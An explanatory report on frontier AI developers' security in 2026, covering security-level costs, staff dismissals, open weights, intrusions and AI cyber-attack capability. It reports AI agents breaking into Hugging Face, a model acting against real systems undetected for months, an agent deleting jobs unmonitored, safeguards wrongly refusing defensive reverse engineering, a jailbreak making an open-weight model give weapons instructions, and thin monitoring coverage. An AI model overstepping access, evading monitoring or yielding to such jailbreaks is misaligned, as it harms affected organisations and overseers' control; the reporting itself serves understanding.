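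Will DePue, a researcher who resigned from OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that competition is so tense that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security", even to protect themselves from America's greatest adversaries. The Indian Express published the remark in a Reuters story on OpenAI's security. DePue was describing how executives think, not showing that they are right. If he is correct, developers are unlikely to adopt the stricter levels unless someone forces them to.

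### Six weeks at Anthropic

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic gave the clearest public measure of how long security work can delay a new model. It moved the start of pretraining, the first stage of training, from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. It did so because it had decided that its next generation of models needed better security and alignment (making a model's aims match what its developers intend) than it could then provide. The company will wait longer if it isn't satisfied by January, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

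In addition to the delay, the effort drew staff from other work. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to security, alignment, monitoring and safeguards, and was now moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders, Mathur reports. It set up highly restricted clusters to train and run its most sensitive models, and plans to move more research into similar environments to protect its algorithmic insights. It also fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems and began replacing outside software with its own, which Claude helps to write. Amodei said that neither a security incident nor a credible fear of one caused the delay.

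In a passage that StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", given that American companies seldom lead each other by more than a few months, or Chinese models by more than six to 12 months. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead, and between 12% and 23% of a lead of six to 12 months. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, had recently estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, losing six weeks may set the company back about as much as losing 12 weeks would have the year before.

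Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* points out that smaller-scale research continues during the delay, so the true cost could be lower. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post suspected that Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent the time refining them anyway. Outsiders can't rule this out. The delay also serves both alignment and security, and Anthropic has not given a breakdown of the six weeks.

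However, the six weeks don't include the daily inconvenience of working in restricted clusters, which will continue after January. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that Amodei presents the measures as experiments, not permanent commitments. The episode therefore gives a rough estimate of the burden of one improvement at one company. It is little help in estimating the burden of SL5, which would be far greater.

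### When a delay is worth it

Amodei accepts much of the speed objection. He considers a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that companies have to improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm can keep up. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi thinks the American lead over China is larger than Amodei suggests, and large enough to allow reasonable precautions.

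Whether stricter security is worth slower research depends on how far a theft would set the developer back. Suppose a rival is six months behind and would catch up at once if it stole the developer's best model. Security that cut the yearly chance of such a theft from 50% to 10% would save an average of 0.4 × 6, or 2.4 months of lead a year, which is as much as the developer would lose from a 20% slowdown in research. With these invented figures, the security would be worthwhile if it slowed research by 5%, but not if it slowed research by 40%. The calculation leaves out harm to the public, which is a reason for more security. It also leaves out the other rivals, which is a reason for less, because they all gain when the developer slows down but get nothing from one thief's success.

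Neglecting security can also cause delays. *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman) reports that two employees emailed senior executives months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, saying that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time, according to a letter from members of Congress described in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026). By the time the members wrote the letter, at the end of October, OpenAI had paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. Nobody can show that better monitoring would have avoided the pause, but rushing the tests now looks like a mistake.

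The objection that strict security slows work down is weak against SL2, which is mostly ordinary good practice. At SL3 it applies to a few groups, such as interpretability researchers, who would have to rebuild their tools. It is much stronger against the SL5 draft, which bans interactive coding in the environment that holds the weights.

### Secrecy inside a research company

AI research grew out of universities, where scientists discussed their work openly. OpenAI and Anthropic have tried to keep some of that openness, because it attracts staff and helps people have new ideas. A researcher who hears over lunch about a colleague's failed experiment may see how to fix it or avoid repeating it. Compartments prevent many of these conversations, which is one reason RAND's experts expected a large loss of productivity at ISL4 and ISL5.

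Strict vetting also makes it harder to hire foreign researchers, on whom American developers depend. A citizenship requirement would exclude most foreign agents, but if one foreign candidate in a thousand worked for an intelligence service, it would also turn away 999 honest applicants for each agent. The service could still recruit a citizen. Individual checks are fairer and probably more useful, but they take time, and a good researcher with several offers may not wait.

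Strict security also makes work harder for outside safety researchers, who may need to know how a model works to judge whether it is safe. That is the information the developer most wants to hide. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic promised METR's staff "employee-like access" to its offices and internal systems. It told employees to share information with them, but excluded some categories, including model architectures, because of the risk of leaks. OpenAI ran a pilot with METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit, and METR said that OpenAI redacted some of what METR could publish. thezvi concludes that the companies have not entirely kept their promise of full access because they need to protect intellectual property.

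The architecture can determine whether anyone can monitor the model. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Staff can read these steps for signs of misbehaviour, and OpenAI's researchers used them to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. A model designed to reason for longer without writing anything down might perform better, but would be harder to supervise. An evaluator who isn't allowed to know about the architecture could miss the switch to such a design. The developer could show the design to a few evaluators who publish only their conclusions, if it trusted them as much as its own engineers.

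### The OpenAI dismissals

On 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, in a dispute over company secrets. The fullest account is a Wall Street Journal report, which appears in Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

That summer, Balesni and others at OpenAI had proposed that AI companies agree not to build models that hide their chain of thought. On 1 September, the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. OpenAI treated the article as a possible leak and tried to trace the source, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. It suspected the three of passing information to Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research. Its security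 team asked them to unlock their personal phones, and found that some of them had set their Signal messages with Greenblatt to disappear.

OpenAI says that the three broke clear policies on sensitive information and that it did not dismiss them for raising safety concerns. A company statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026) refers to a significant breach of trust beyond what the researchers have described, but does not explain it. OpenAI told the Journal that it had not approved the use of Signal, though this was not the only reason for the dismissals.

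The researchers deny giving confidential information to anyone outside the company. Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact with METR during the Hugging Face investigation. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes a post in which he says the company told him the problem was how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. Balesni says OpenAI had authorised him to discuss his proposal with Greenblatt, and that he removed company secrets before sharing it. Wang says the company accused her of repeatedly opening an executive's email. She says she had asked it to remove her access almost a year earlier, and that she had opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once. A spokeswoman replied that the access itself was not the problem. Greenblatt denies that he leaked anything to The Information.

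Outsiders can't decide who is right while OpenAI keeps its evidence private. An investigator has good reason to suspect disappearing messages, because nobody can check them afterwards. But Korbak is also right that they are a common precaution, since they leave less for a thief who gets the phone. OpenAI had a similar dispute in April 2024, when it dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had warned the board about Chinese spying, over an alleged leak. He said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers.

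The dismissals may have silenced other employees. Korbak says that former colleagues are now afraid to talk to outside groups or raise safety concerns, and the three wrote in an open letter that such dismissals "are chilling the open culture OpenAI has prized", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. These reports come from people with a grievance, but in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, thezvi also expected people to speak less freely, whatever the facts turned out to be. That seems likely when nobody outside the inquiry knows what the three did wrong. On 29 October, twenty House Democrats asked OpenAI to promise not to dismiss staff for sharing safety information. OpenAI says it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns.

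Frightened employees are bad for security as well as safety, because the security team needs them to report suspicious colleagues, lost laptops and tests that nobody is monitoring. RAND recommends protection for whistleblowers as early as ISL2, and Korbak wants companies to write clear rules on how staff may talk to auditors. Such rules would name the approved channels and list what employees must not discuss. Companies could adopt them easily and still keep a training method strictly secret. The damage to research and hiring is mainly an argument against ISL4 and ISL5, but vague rules and unexplained punishments can discourage people from speaking up at any security level.

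### The case for open weights

The third group of critics questions whether developers should keep their weights secret at all. After reports in July 2026 that American officials might stop US companies from using Chinese open-weight models, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, responded with a letter urging policymakers not to prohibit open weights. They wrote that open models "broaden defensive capability, increase transparency, and allow vulnerabilities to be discovered and remediated", according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. The companies acknowledged that these models carry real risks, but argued that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need comparably capable models to detect, simulate and respond to attacks.

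For example, when Hugging Face investigated the break-in by OpenAI's agents, it turned to advanced closed models for help with reverse engineering (working out what a program does from the program itself). The models' safeguards wrongly flagged the work as an attack and blocked it, so the company used open-weight models instead. A defender who depends on a closed model needs its developer's permission, perhaps during an emergency. OpenAI, whose best models are closed, also thinks that broader access to capable AI could favour defenders by making flaws quicker to find and fix, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment* (2026).

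Anthropic did not sign the letter, and a few days later it published a reply by Amodei, who said the company had never asked for a ban on open weights. He considers open models without dangerous capabilities a public good, and agrees that they increase competition and give customers more control. He argues that banning American businesses from using open models would be useless against criminals and would protect American AI companies from competition. In his view, it would also do nothing about the danger that worries him most, an authoritarian government secretly training a powerful model for its own army and police.

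He disagrees with the letter about defence because wider access might help attackers more than defenders, especially in biology. A sufficiently capable model might quickly help someone turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials, while vaccines and other defences take years to develop and distribute. Nobody can withdraw weights after publication, and safeguards on them are very hard to maintain. He wants mandatory tests of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, to determine which are safe to release.

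A test by Mindgard, a company that sells AI security, supports his point about safeguards. Its researchers persuaded Kimi 2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, that it was running in a sealed test environment. The model then gave instructions for making bombs and chemical weapons, and wrote instructions for a second assistant with even fewer restrictions. The process took a week. Closed models can fail in the same way, but their developer can see the misuse and close the account. CBS News found more than 8,000 models on Hugging Face under the search term "abliterated", which describes models modified to remove their refusals.

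Both sides have money at stake, since Anthropic sells access to closed models and Nvidia sells chips to people who run open ones. Both may also be right, but about different dangers. Wide access could well help defenders in cybersecurity, because a software company can often fix a flaw within days of finding it, but nobody can distribute a vaccine that fast. The case for openness is therefore strongest for models that are useful in computer security but give little help in developing biological weapons, and a developer would have to test for both capabilities before publishing a model.

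If a model is safe to publish, this objection applies to any strict protection of its weights, including SL2, because the company would be guarding something the public ought to have. The objection also weakens the case for protecting a closed model that is no better than those anyone can download. It doesn't justify careless protection of a more capable closed model, because publication gives a model to attackers and defenders alike, while theft gives it only to the thief. Someone who accepts everything in the July letter should still want to prevent such a theft.

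A developer could give security teams some of the benefit without releasing the weights. OpenAI has offered some of its cyber capabilities only to defenders it trusts. This access would have helped Hugging Face only if OpenAI had already approved the company, and smaller organisations may never get approval. A developer that publishes its weights still needs to protect them until testing is finished. It also has to prevent tampering, since a backdoor in the published file would reach everyone who downloaded it.

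## How well developers are protected today

Stricter security is more worthwhile for a developer with weak defences than for one that can already stop most of its attackers. There is little public evidence on how well developers are protected, and most of it concerns OpenAI and Anthropic. It suggests that their model weights are fairly safe from criminals but not from a capable state, and that an intruder can reach their code and internal conversations more easily than the weights.

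### Ratings by outsiders

On 4 December 2026, the Financial Times, citing two unnamed people, reported security assessments that rated both companies at or just below SL3. Reuters could not verify the report. The accounts of it in Daily Sabah and ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026) don't identify the assessors or specify whether they tested the defences or only read descriptions of them. "Just below" is also vague, since it might describe a company missing three of RAND's 262 controls for SL3 or one missing 80.

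Brianna Rosen, a former White House National Security Council official who has studied security at OpenAI and Anthropic, said on the record that the two companies are "not even fully at Rand SL-3" and that a state like China could defeat much stronger defences than that (Gupta, *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*). Being named makes her claim more credible, but it isn't necessarily independent confirmation, because she may have seen the same assessments as the newspaper's other sources. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser who led intelligence operations at the NSA, said the companies could do a lot more and that someone should require them to.

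Two earlier estimates are roughly consistent with the rating. In May 2025, Thiergart thought most frontier developers were between finishing SL2 and being solidly at SL3. A few might have begun on SL4, and some she didn't name seemed much further behind. This was her own estimate, since no developer had published its level. She also said that researchers' laptops sometimes still held weights, which SL2 forbids, and this supports the lower end of her range. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a spring 2026 essay, put the leading companies broadly at SL3. Taken at face value, these estimates imply that the typical developer rose by at most one level in a year and a half.

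SL3 would be enough if only criminals wanted the weights. But in 2024 American authorities warned technology start-ups that China and other adversaries were trying harder to get their confidential data, according to Babel's *FT* article on OpenAI's security. The models have since become more useful to spies. In the same week as the December report, the NSA warned that undisclosed discoveries by AI companies posed a significant threat to encryption, although American officials said the danger was neither immediate nor widespread.

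A single rating for a whole company can also obscure how well its most dangerous models are protected. *Closing the AI Security Gap* points out that developers keep some versions of their models without safeguards, for testing, and others trained to misbehave so that researchers can study them. A thief who took a version without safeguards wouldn't have to remove any. Developers also have unreleased models that may be more capable than anything on sale. In August 2026, for example, Anthropic disclosed an internal model that was somewhat more capable than its Mythos 5 and that it had no plans to release.

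The essay therefore recommends that each company list all its internal models, work out what a thief could do with each, and protect the riskier ones against at least OC4, the routine operations of leading states. This would cost less than raising the whole company to SL4, and the security team would learn how researchers cope with the stricter rules before applying them more widely.

### What Anthropic admits

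Anthropic's ASL-3 standard leaves out some attackers, such as sophisticated insiders and states with new chains of zero-days. In its February 2026 risk report, the company wrote that stopping them would take investments "beyond what we've currently achieved". It kept both exclusions in its August report and added that no frontier developer could stop such attackers, according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

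These admissions are better evidence than two anonymous sources, because a company has little reason to exaggerate its own weakness. They also support the newspaper's rating of Anthropic, because a company that doesn't claim to stop insiders with access to the weights hasn't fully reached SL3. Anthropic's statement about other developers is weaker evidence, because it can't inspect its rivals' defences and it looks better if nobody else has done more.

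Both reports list the same ten notable controls. Several of them make a stolen password less useful:

- Staff log in with a physical security key, from a device that Anthropic has approved.
- Cloud accounts with special privileges have to prove their identity again every hour.
- Sensitive systems refuse commands from outside approved network locations, even if the login is valid.

By 2025, Anthropic had announced measures that require a second employee to approve access to the model weights, limit outgoing data, and allow only approved software on staff computers. Cloud rules also block anyone from saving the weights outside the protected area, and the company divides its network into segments and monitors it centrally for unusual activity.

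*Closing the AI Security Gap* notes that the rule on approved software belongs to SL4. The limits on outgoing data are a step towards SL4, but SL4 requires hardware to enforce them, and Anthropic enforces them in the network. However, none of the ten controls makes staff work through software that doesn't let them open the weights file, which is the most important change at SL3. Anthropic may have such software, since it planned something similar in 2024 and doesn't claim the list is complete.

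The August list has caveats on six of the ten controls, but Anthropic redacted the caveats and doesn't reveal which controls they concern. Readers therefore can't tell how well most of the listed controls work.

*Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security*, an online post, argues that the company may fall short even of its own standard, ASL-3, which is supposed to stop corporate spies. Anthropic runs its models on cloud providers' computers, so a dishonest employee of Amazon, Google or Microsoft might be able to reach the weights. The post argues that the standard's exclusion for insiders was not meant to cover another company's staff, and that its exclusion for states doesn't fit them either. Anthropic could reply that a cloud engineer with access to the right machines is a sophisticated insider under its broad definition, but then it would meet the standard only because the standard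 doesn't require protection against that engineer.

Anthropic expects its security to become harder to maintain, for three reasons. It is adding computers from several providers, some with less mature security than others. It also thinks that AI is improving attackers' abilities faster than defences are maturing. Finally, as it checks customers more carefully and makes distillation harder, rivals have fewer alternatives to stealing the weights, so theft becomes relatively more attractive.

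### What OpenAI has done

Much of the public detail about OpenAI's defences comes from a Financial Times report published in July 2025. The company began tightening its security in 2024 and sped up after the Chinese developer DeepSeek released a competing model in January 2025. According to Babel, OpenAI moved much of its proprietary technology to computers with no internet connection. To protect its model weights, it blocked all internet connections it had not specifically approved. Some rooms now open only to staff whose fingerprints are on file.

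OpenAI also introduced "information tents", which resemble RAND's compartments. Staff who worked on its o1 model, codenamed Strawberry, had to check that a colleague was in the Strawberry tent before discussing the model with them in a shared office. Wilkins's *Increasingly Paranoid OpenAI Has Installed Fingerprint Scanners and Airgapped Systems* suggests that the company may have been worried about Meta as well as China. Meta was reportedly offering some OpenAI staff nine-figure bonuses to join it. Researchers who leave take their knowledge of OpenAI's methods with them, and tents limit how many methods each one knows.

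These measures are sensible, and some match RAND's recommendations for its third security level. But a list of measures doesn't show how consistently a company applies them. A year after the report, outsiders got into the repository where OpenAI kept most of its code.

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic disputed the December rating in the replies that ProtoThema and Gupta report. OpenAI said that protecting its models was one of its main priorities and that it used several layers of defence, including AI tools. Anthropic said it had invested significantly in protecting its weights, but that defending them against states would require more investment and help from the government. Rosen also thinks the companies need government help, especially access to classified assessments of who might attack them.

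OpenAI spokeswoman Elana Widmann told Reuters that the company was one of the most targeted organisations in the world and invested heavily in protecting itself against insiders, criminals and states, The Indian Express reports. Her statement is compatible with SL3, since a company can spend a great deal on defending itself against a state without being able to stop one.

### The other developers

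None of these ratings is specific to Google, Meta, xAI or any Chinese developer, so they don't establish that the whole industry is at SL3. Google DeepMind's framework recommends levels from SL2 to SL4 for different models, but these recommendations don't show what the company has put in place. Thiergart describes Google as the company most people consider a leader in security, yet Google took well over a year to catch Linwei Ding, the engineer who copied its files. That case is evidence about Google's control of insiders a few years ago, but reveals little about how it protects Gemini's weights now.

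The leak of Meta's LLaMA model is even less informative, because Meta had already shared those weights with outsiders.

DeepSeek suffered a large cyberattack on 27 January 2025, the day its chatbot became the most popular free app in Apple's App Store. Babel doesn't report whether the attackers got in. DeepSeek publishes the weights of its main models, so nobody needs to steal them, but it still has reasons to protect its unreleased models, training methods and users' conversations.

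### Four intrusions

The table compares four cases in which outsiders got into systems at OpenAI or Anthropic, or used a model without permission.

| Date and company | Route | What they reached | How the company found out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, OpenAI | An outsider hacked into the internal messaging system | Details about GPT-4, in Slack channels open to all staff | Not stated in Reuters' account |
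| April 2026, Anthropic | Contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform to get an API key | Use of Claude Mythos Preview and other models | A tip from outside |
| July 2026, OpenAI | Researchers from a security firm, Hacktron AI, broke into employees' ChatGPT accounts | Some internal systems, including the shared code repository | Hacktron told the company |
| October 2026, Anthropic | AI agents run by a start-up, Cathedral, exploited flaws in other companies' business software | Sales, personnel and IT systems, including Slack messages | Cathedral reported it, though Anthropic says its monitoring had already flagged some of the activity |

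The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* gives the fullest account of the April case. The unauthorised access route stayed open for several weeks. For about two of those weeks, it gave access to Mythos Preview, then one of Anthropic's most capable models. Anthropic closed it within 90 minutes of learning about it. This is probably the incident the press reported that month, in which an unauthorised group reached the model through a contractor on the day Anthropic announced the model's limited release.

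The contractors could use the model but not copy it, so Anthropic could end the misuse by cancelling a key, which would not have worked if they had stolen the weights. However, the model ran on that platform without the filters that block help with biological weapons, so for two weeks the contractors could use it without those filters, as someone with stolen weights could permanently.

A larger problem on the same platforms was that about 50,000 people used Anthropic's models with those filters switched off from May 2025 to April 2026. Outside firms, rather than Anthropic, had vetted these people. Anthropic wrote that a malicious person could probably have got a job at one of these firms. RAND's experts thought only a state was likely to place a candidate inside a developer, but the developer's suppliers can be much easier to join.

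**Hacktron.** Three researchers used an Anthropic model to take over the ChatGPT accounts of several OpenAI employees. Through those accounts they reached internal systems, including the shared repository, so a product that OpenAI sells to the public gave them a way into its research. OpenAI thanked the researchers and said that it had reduced the risk of similar attacks and that the repository held no weights.

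Staff at Cathedral, a start-up then only a few months old, spent several days trying to break into Anthropic's own software and failed. They then used AI agents, which found a way in through other suppliers' business software in less than 12 hours, according to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*. The agents reached meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and Slack messages. In some of the Slack channels, employees discussed sensitive details of models, The Indian Express reports.

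The two companies disagree about how serious this was. Anthropic says Cathedral exaggerated the danger to national security and broke the rules of Anthropic's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to find flaws, by not disclosing everything it had done. Cathedral says it looked at as little data as possible. Both have money at stake. Cathedral sells security services and had recently signed contracts with three federal agencies, while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public.

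Alex Stamos, the head of information security at the AI company Cognition, works for neither party and called the findings serious after reviewing them, according to Inc. Russia, a business news site relaying a Washington Post report. He thought they showed a gap in how Anthropic manages outside software, although he described connections to such software as a problem for the whole industry. Anthropic disconnected the affected services until their suppliers had fixed the flaws, and there was no sign that anyone else had exploited the flaws.

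Some leaks happened without an intruder. In March 2026, Anthropic misconfigured a publishing system and revealed Mythos Preview earlier than it intended. The same month, it accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool.

### What the intruders did not reach

The companies say no intruder took model weights in any of the four cases, which is consistent with a rating of about SL3. That rating covers only the weights, and intruders can still steal email from a developer that protects its weights well.

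The cases show that modest attackers can get into the rest of the company. Hacktron had a team of three, compared with the ten professionals of an OC3 operation. Cathedral had more money, but its agents needed less than a day. A developer that discusses unreleased models in Slack puts its ideas where such attackers can reach them. Even ISL2 prohibits sending secrets through insecure channels.

Stolen personnel records are also a danger, because someone who knows what each researcher earns and which ones have just received job offers can better guess who might accept a bribe or a flattering approach from a rival. A company that reports only whether an intruder took weights or source code omits this danger.

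Security researchers normally stop once they have proved their point, so the fact that nobody took the weights also does not show that they were safe. The last layers of defence might or might not have held if the researchers had continued. To find out, a developer would have to hire a team and tell it to try to reach the weights.

### Thefts that nobody notices

In all three cases from 2026, the company received a tip or a report from outside, which a foreign intelligence service would not have provided about its own success. The company's own monitoring had detected something beforehand in only one case, and then only part of the activity.

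Anthropic has also been slow to notice what its own models were doing. In a follow-up letter to the company, Rep. Casar's office pointed out that a model had acted against real systems during a test in April 2026, and that the incident had gone undetected for roughly three months. Anthropic did not begin reviewing its test records until two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure.

*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes an agent that deleted a large number of computing jobs on one of the company's most sensitive clusters. Staff discovered that the agent had been running without monitoring, but only because the jobs had disappeared. Anthropic believes the deletion was an accident but has no monitoring record that could confirm this. An intruder who only copied files would not have left such an obvious trace.

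No developer can check everything its AI models do. Anthropic's systems check all the output of some common internal tools, but only 0.2% of the traffic in the category where the incidents during tests occurred. If the system picks 0.2% of all exchanges at random, it has about an 18% chance of checking at least one exchange in a harmful episode of 100. Anthropic has separate systems to detect human intruders, but how well those work is not public.

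The lack of a reported theft is therefore weak evidence that none has happened. If spies had stolen weights three times and each theft had a 30% chance of becoming public, there would be about a 34% chance (0.7³) that the public had heard of none of them. If each theft had a 90% chance of becoming public, that figure would be 0.1%. The lack of reports is therefore reassuring only if developers detect and announce most thefts. According to RAND's experts, most top-level state operations stay secret.

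A developer that discovered a theft might also keep quiet about it. The American state laws would not require a report until someone was hurt, and the report required in Europe goes to the AI Office, not to the public. Announcing the theft would embarrass the company and might worry investors, though the warning could help customers and other developers.

Self-assessment can also miss problems that the company doesn't know about, as Anthropic acknowledges. When it discovered that the filters had been off for 11 months, it found that the same setting had also switched off the records that would have revealed the problem. It concluded that there was an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". The Next Web reports that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can demand an outside audit of the risk reports but had not done so by August.

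A mock attack like those Nevo proposes would help more than an audit of documents. A developer could publish how long the attackers were inside before anyone noticed, and how far they got, without revealing their route.

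## How capable AI changes attack and defence

RAND classifies attackers by how many people, months and dollars they have. In 2024 these figures were a fair measure of skill, because a group that wanted more skill had to hire more people. Now a group can have AI models do some of the work for the price of the computing power. Developers use the same models to repair their own systems. They also let AI agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) work inside those systems, where an agent can do as much damage as a dishonest employee.

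### Breaking into simulated networks

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, measures models' attack skill on cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks. One range, The Last Ones, requires 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts in April 2026. It averaged 22 steps, against 16 for the next best model. A later version of Mythos Preview succeeded in six of ten attempts.

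That network was an easy target. It had deliberate weaknesses and no active defenders, and the model started with access to it and was not penalised for setting off alarms.

Zero Energy, the simulated research company network in AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), has stronger defences and no deliberately planted attack route. AISI and a security company spent five months building it, with help from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK's authority on cyber defence. The network has separate corporate, management and research domains, protected internal traffic and automated security software. The models started without a login and had to gain administrative control of the research domain.

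AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve its hardened cyber range. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 attempts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per run. The earlier GPT-6 Astra solved every run it finished, at a median of 42.6 hours and $429, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. A model with a true success rate of 78% would succeed in all 12 attempts about one time in 20, so the result doesn't prove that GPT-6.2 Astra always succeeds, but the improvement over Sol is far too large to be luck.

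The test still left out much of what a real intruder would face. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no security team was watching, and one important Windows protection was off because it didn't work well in the simulation. A mistake in the router settings also let the models reach internal services without first breaking into the outer machines. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that he also said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

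Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation, found that the model could consistently find and exploit serious flaws in a range of targets, but did not defeat fully hardened ones. It scored 52% for evading detection, almost the same as Sol's 51%. The evasion score matters a good deal to frontier developers because someone stealing weights through an egress limit has to stay hidden for months, while a criminal who wants to wreck a network may need only a few hours.

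### Renting the skill of a stronger group

At the median price, an OC1 amateur's $1,000 budget would pay for five attempts on Zero Energy, and an OC2 professional's $10,000 budget would pay for 59. The real cost would be higher, because an attacker also has to set up the agent, study the target and get a model that will carry out the attack.

The best models are meant to refuse forbidden cyber requests. OpenAI reports that in its own tests with jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of them, compared with 59% for Sol. If each attempt were independent, an attacker who tried ten times would still have about a 59% chance of getting at least one answer from Astra. However, a long attack needs many answers, and OpenAI can close a suspicious account in the meantime.

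Developers cannot cut off an attacker's access to an open-weight model by closing an account. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the best open-weight models matched closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. The open-weight models' safeguards barely hindered the tests. DeepSeek's V4-Pro sometimes refused a task, but it complied after a few more requests. A long run on a cyber range cost roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, though V4-Pro also made less progress. Haigh expects open models to match Astra's cyber abilities during 2027.

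AISI also estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete with 80% reliability, measured by how long they take a human expert. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 every 4.7 months. Over a year, the length would grow by a factor of 2.8 at the first rate and almost six at the second. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that two models released that spring exceeded even the faster trend, but also that the estimates depend on only six tasks of eight hours or more.

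Results from a trial of human attackers are less alarming. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) gave half of 157 participants access to AI and asked everyone to attempt three attack chains. On the easiest, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and five for people with technical training. Nearly everyone failed the two harder chains with or without AI, and most of the differences were too small to rule out chance. Half of the participants with AI had requests refused.

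The two kinds of result are compatible. The trial ran from September 2025 to January 2026, before Mythos Preview existed, and used models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. It measured how well people worked with an assistant, whereas success on AISI's ranges did not depend on a user knowing what to ask. A weak group gains much more from a model that can carry out the whole attack than from one that answers questions.

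The NCSC has reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026. The attackers used known weaknesses, and their tools gave them no ability that ordinary attackers lacked, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears*. But the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent. Prime Minister Andy Burnham said that AI tools appeared to have enabled a November attack on Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, but investigators had not finished their work.

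### Whether the security levels still fit

A model can supply technical skill and labour, but RAND's classes also differ in abilities it can't supply, such as walking into a building disguised as a cleaner, intercepting a shipment of chips or protecting a spy from arrest. A small group with an excellent model might therefore resemble OC4 when it attacks software and OC1 when it tries to enter a guarded building. RAND lists 15 attack vectors in the four categories concerned mainly with intrusion, and 12 that involve physical access or human intelligence. The feasibility scores for weak attackers are likely to have become outdated much faster for the intrusion vectors.

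Small improvements in attack can also compound across layers of defence. If AI doubles an attacker's chance of getting through each independent layer from 30% to 60%, the chance of getting through two layers rises from 9% to 36%, and the chance of getting through the four layers at SL4 rises from under 1% to about 13%.

Some of the controls also assume that attacks move at human speed. SL2 allows seven days for security updates on staff devices, and SL3 allows two days for critical ones, while the NCSC now advises organisations to fix vulnerabilities within hours. A physical egress limit holds up better, because an intruder's skill can't increase the rate at which a cable carries data.

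RAND's idea of matching the defence to the attacker therefore still works, but a headcount is no longer enough to define the attacker. A developer could keep RAND's budget for each class of attacker and add the best model that class could plausibly get. A red team testing a system against OC2, for instance, would employ its one professional and also spend $10,000 on a capable model without safeguards. The developer would have to repeat the test whenever a much stronger model became available, because a pass might mean little six months later.

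### Finding and repairing flaws

OpenAI has used its models to search its own systems on a large scale. In a security sprint that took priority over everything except critical business operations, more than 250 people worked on over 100 service areas. They closed 53 urgent or high-priority issues on the first day. The sprint grew into what OpenAI calls a Defense Factory, an automated process with five stages.

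| Stage | What the agents do | What OpenAI reports |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | List the systems and who runs them | Staff began urgent repairs before the list was complete |
| Discovery | Scan code and look for routes an attacker could take | 37% of findings were duplicates |
| Validation | Try to reproduce each flaw in an isolated copy of the system | They reproduced 19.5% of findings; 0.81% were false positives after this stage |
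| Ownership | Send each flaw to the team responsible | Teams accepted 90.6% of the assignments |
| Repair | Write a patch, test it and check it after release | Engineers reversed 0.53% of the fixes |

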